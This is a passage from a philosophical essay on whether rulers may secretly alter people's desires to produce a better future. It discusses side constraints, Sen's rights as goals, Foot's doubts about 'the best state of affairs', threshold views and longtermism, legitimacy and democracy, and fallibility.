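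An example in Sen's (2005) *Human Rights and Capabilities* isolates this kind of wrong. Natasha has thought it over and decided to go out for the evening, which would be perfectly safe. If authoritarian guardians of society force her to stay at home, she loses both the evening she wanted and the chance to decide for herself. If they order her to go out instead, she does what she had planned, but they have still taken the decision from her. Likewise, rulers who imposed a change on people who were about to choose it anyway would wrong them without making their lives go any differently.

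Another reply to the charge of irrationality appeals to *agent-relative* reasons, which refer back to the person who has them. A father has a special reason to look after his own children, beyond any reason he has to want all children looked after. Perhaps morality likewise gives each person the aim of not imposing changes on others, instead of giving everyone the shared aim of keeping impositions rare. If so, the government that refuses fully achieves its aim, and the movement fails to achieve its own.

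Scheffler agrees that purely agent-relative aims are not paradoxical. An egoist does not contradict himself by pursuing his own advantage, even when this leaves other people less able to pursue theirs. But Scheffler doubts that ordinary morality can use this defence, because it condemns violations from a standpoint wider than the interests of the person acting. Without that standpoint, it could not explain why someone should refrain from a violation that would benefit him. If each person's duty to refrain comes from this wider objection to violations, it is odd that following the duty should sometimes lead to more of them.

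The aim would have to refer to a time as well as a person. Suppose the government expects to give in to temptation and carry out the five later alterations itself, unless it alters people today to make them more suspicious of it. If it aims to minimize its own impositions, it should alter them today, but a side constraint still forbids this. The difference matters because states last long enough that they could excuse almost any imposition as a way of restraining themselves later.

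Scheffler leaves open the possibility that maximising is only part of practical reason, and promises suggest that he may be right to. A woman who has promised to keep a friend's secret does not usually think of promise-keeping as something to increase. If she learned that revealing the secret would lead five strangers to keep theirs, she might well think this had nothing to do with her promise. Scheffler would want more than such examples, because the reasoning that makes constraints seem irrational is as natural as the reaction that supports them. Constraints lack a complete explanation, but the alternative is also hard to believe, because it requires people who detest secret alteration to carry it out.

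### Rights as goals

In *Rights as Goals*, the economist Sen (1985) offers a compromise, treating the fulfilment of rights as one of the goals by which people should judge states of affairs. This corrects a weakness in side constraints. A constraint against assault forbids people to commit one, but does not by itself give a bystander a reason to stop one. A constraint against damaging property may even forbid her to break a stranger's window to reach a telephone and call for help. If rights are goals, she has a reason to act, and preventing the assault can outweigh the damage to the window.

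Under this proposal, the government should still carry out one alteration to prevent five if every alteration counts equally. Sen can resist this result because he allows a person's own role to affect how she evaluates an outcome, as when Arjuna objects that he would have to do the killing himself. Suppose the government counts its own alteration as ten times as bad as one by somebody else. It should then refuse to carry out one alteration to prevent five, but should carry out one to prevent eleven.

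Someone who gave infinite weight to their own violations would refuse whatever the number. Nozick calls such devices "gimmicky" in a footnote, since they only rewrite a side constraint in the language of goals. A finite weight would make the constraint strong without making it absolute. But a ranking that depends on who would carry out the alteration is a guide for that person, and a spectator who will carry out no alteration cannot use it to decide which future to hope for.

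### Foot's doubt about "the best state of affairs"

All these views assume that one future can be better than another overall. The British philosopher Philippa Foot questioned this assumption in *Utilitarianism and the Virtues* (1985). Scheffler explains that she traces the appeal of utilitarianism to the thought that it can never be right to choose the worse of two states of affairs. Most opponents of utilitarianism accept that this thought makes sense but argue that it is false. Foot doubts that "a better state of affairs" has the meaning the thought requires.

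Introducing an interview with Foot, Voorhoeve describes her as returning phrases such as "a better state of affairs" to their everyday use, in describing what a benevolent person should want. If rescuers can ride out to save either a large group or a small one, a benevolent person would want them to save the larger group, and it makes sense to call this the better result. But justice is also a virtue, and its rules about rights, honesty and fair shares limit what we may do out of benevolence. Foot thinks that when justice forbids an act, we cannot go on to ask whether the act and its results would together make a better state of affairs, so a person who refuses to act unjustly has not chosen a worse one.

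In the 1983 version of her paper, Foot stated outright that the expression has no meaning in such cases. According to Scheffler, she dropped this claim in the 1985 version but still held that the expression has no clear sense there unless one already accepts a consequentialist theory. Foot ends by suggesting that there is "simply a blank" where consequentialists see the best state of affairs, and she points out that Aristotle's ethics and Rawls's account of justice do without the idea.

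If Foot is right, the question of whether C is as good as A overall has no clear meaning. We can say that people in C live well, which a benevolent person will welcome, and that C's rulers acted unjustly, but no further judgement combines these into an overall verdict. Yet her view may still favour A. In the 1983 version, she says that a benevolent person does not wish for a killing that minimises killings, whoever would carry it out. By the same reasoning, a good spectator would not wish for C's secret alteration together with its benefits, and could hope for A without ranking it against C.

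Scheffler objects that people understand what it means to say that violating someone's rights would produce better results, and often describe moral dilemmas this way. He also points out that the puzzle about constraints does not depend on the disputed phrase. The government can see that its refusal will lead to five alterations instead of one, and it need only prefer that there be none. Finally, he argues that if the phrase made no sense, it would be hard to explain why utilitarianism troubles people who reject it.

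Long futures add another difficulty, since nearly all of them contain some injustice. Suppose two futures each contain one theft, followed by a thousand happy years in the first and a thousand years of plague in the second. The first is plainly better. Foot could agree if her restriction applies only to the results of an unjust act that someone is considering, not to every future that contains an injustice. But then her restriction would not stop anyone from comparing what follows an injustice that is already over.

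### Constraints that give way

Few people believe that rights can never be overridden. In *Killing and Letting Die*, Foot accepts that other considerations can override a right in exceptional circumstances, and gives Elizabeth Anscombe's example of destroying someone's house to stop a fire from spreading. She adds that interfering with people usually takes more justification than withholding help from them. Rescuers driving to save five people from the tide may leave one person to die in some other disaster, but they may not drive over a man trapped on the road. The difference, in her terms, is between letting a fatal sequence of events continue and starting one. This suggests a reason for the government to refuse, since it would be starting an alteration itself, whereas the movement would be responsible for the later ones.

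Foot also thinks it can be permissible to divert an existing danger, as when someone turns a runaway tram towards a track with fewer people on it. An official might therefore be allowed to redirect one of the movement's alterations from a large province to a small one, even if he would never be allowed to start one himself.

On a *threshold view*, a constraint holds until breaking it would prevent a sufficiently great harm. A person might refuse to drive over the trapped man to save five people but agree to do it to save five million. The threshold is hard to set because any exact number looks arbitrary. Nozick says in a footnote that he hopes largely to avoid the question of whether constraints are absolute or give way to prevent "catastrophic moral horror". Schmidt and Barrett cite the footnote as evidence that even he thought such horrors might override rights, but he only raises the possibility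 there.

Schmidt and Barrett present an argument, adapted from Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, that would put many choices about the long-term future above any plausible threshold:

1. When the amount of value at stake is very high, it outweighs other moral considerations, so the consequences largely determine which institutions people should choose.
2. When people choose between institutions that affect the expected value of the long-term future, the amount of value at stake is very high.
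3. So the expected consequences largely determine which of these institutions people should choose.

The second step relies on the number of people who may live in the future. Schmidt and Barrett report a fairly conservative estimate of 10¹⁴, or about 10,000 for each person now alive. If extinction would prevent all these lives, reducing its probability by one in a hundred million would save a million lives in expectation. Anyone whose threshold is a million lives, and who applies it to expected lives, must then permit secretly altering everyone's desires for a reduction in risk that nobody could measure.

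She could avoid the conclusion by requiring a substantial probability of disaster, or by rejecting the second step. Schmidt and Barrett mention views on which many small harms cannot together outweigh a large harm to one person, and views on which bringing new people into existence is neither good nor bad.

A threshold for missed benefits is harder to defend than one for disasters. In future E, people changed their society by discussion and settled at 9 points per period instead of C's 10. After *n* further periods, C's total exceeds E's by *n* + 1. If a gain of 1,000 points were enough to justify an imposition, a thousand further periods would justify imposing C, though nobody in E was ever badly off. Any fixed threshold for missed benefits has this problem if the future is long enough. Restricting the exception to catastrophes avoids the problem. C's rulers could not appeal to that exception,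 but defenders of covert moral bioenhancement could, because they assume humanity's survival depends on the treatment.

Preventing even a catastrophe might not require secrecy. Schmidt and Barrett describe Nick Bostrom's question of what society should do if anyone with an undergraduate degree in chemistry could make a pathogen capable of wiping out humanity. Bostrom suggests that constant surveillance might be necessary. This would severely restrict freedom, but a government could propose it openly, voters could approve it, and courts could monitor how officials used it. If an open measure would prevent the disaster, the size of the disaster doesn't justify acting in secret.

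### Legitimacy and democracy

Schmidt and Barrett find that legitimacy conflicts with longtermism more sharply than justice, equality or freedom does. A longtermist can often treat these other values as goals to promote, for instance by trying to make future people freer. Legitimacy is a particular government's right to rule. At a minimum, this right permits the government to use its power over people, and some theorists add that people have a duty to obey. A government cannot gain this permission by creating more legitimacy elsewhere. So C's rulers would not gain the right to govern without consent even if they knew that their successors would always govern with it.

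Changing the theory of legitimacy is one way to reduce the conflict. The philosopher Allen Buchanan argues that states are so powerful and dangerous that only justice is important enough to legitimate them, so a legitimate state must meet minimal standards of justice. Schmidt and Barrett suggest that longtermists could reply that the value of the long-run future is even more important, so a state is legitimate only if it pursues that value appropriately. But this would only make concern for the future a requirement for legitimate rule, and a state could meet that requirement and still lack permission, just as a doctor must care about her patients' health but still needs their consent.

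A more practical problem is that democratic politicians have an incentive to look no further than the next election, and some theorists defend more authoritarian government as a response to climate change. Schmidt and Barrett reply that existing authoritarian governments have poor environmental records, as some of these theorists admit. The only systematic attempt Schmidt and Barrett know of to measure how well governments pursue long-run goals found a strong positive correlation with democracy. This does not prove that democracy is the cause, because democracies also tend to be rich. But democracies may be less likely to make mistaken values permanent, and Schmidt and Barrett conclude that longtermism probably strengthens the argument that democracy is justified by its results.

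### What fallibility can and cannot show

People who want to impose a better future may be wrong about what is better, what their methods will do, or their own motives. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 out of 1,000 plans to impose a better future would turn out well, and that a careful committee approves 90 per cent of the good plans and 20 per cent of the bad ones. It would approve 45 good plans and 190 bad ones, so about four out of five approved plans would fail. When good plans are rare, even a strict review can give a planner little reason for confidence. Secrecy makes mistakes harder to catch, because the people most likely to notice them don't know about the plan.

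Refusing to act can also be a mistake, sometimes a fatal one. But no one has to be right at the start if institutions let people experiment and correct errors. In a later version of their paper, Schmidt and Barrett suggest that, because people's foresight is limited, it may be better to make institutions good at improving themselves than to work towards a blueprint for the distant future.

These are strong reasons against giving anyone the power that C's rulers had. But they cannot settle whether it was wrong to produce C, because in the story nothing went wrong. Someone who objects only that rulers make mistakes can still call these rulers reckless, like a drunk driver who gets home without hitting anyone. But if the rulers knew for certain how the alteration would turn out, they were not reckless. Anyone who still thinks they acted wrongly must object to the imposition itself, that is,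 to the rulers deciding what other people would want without those people's agreement.
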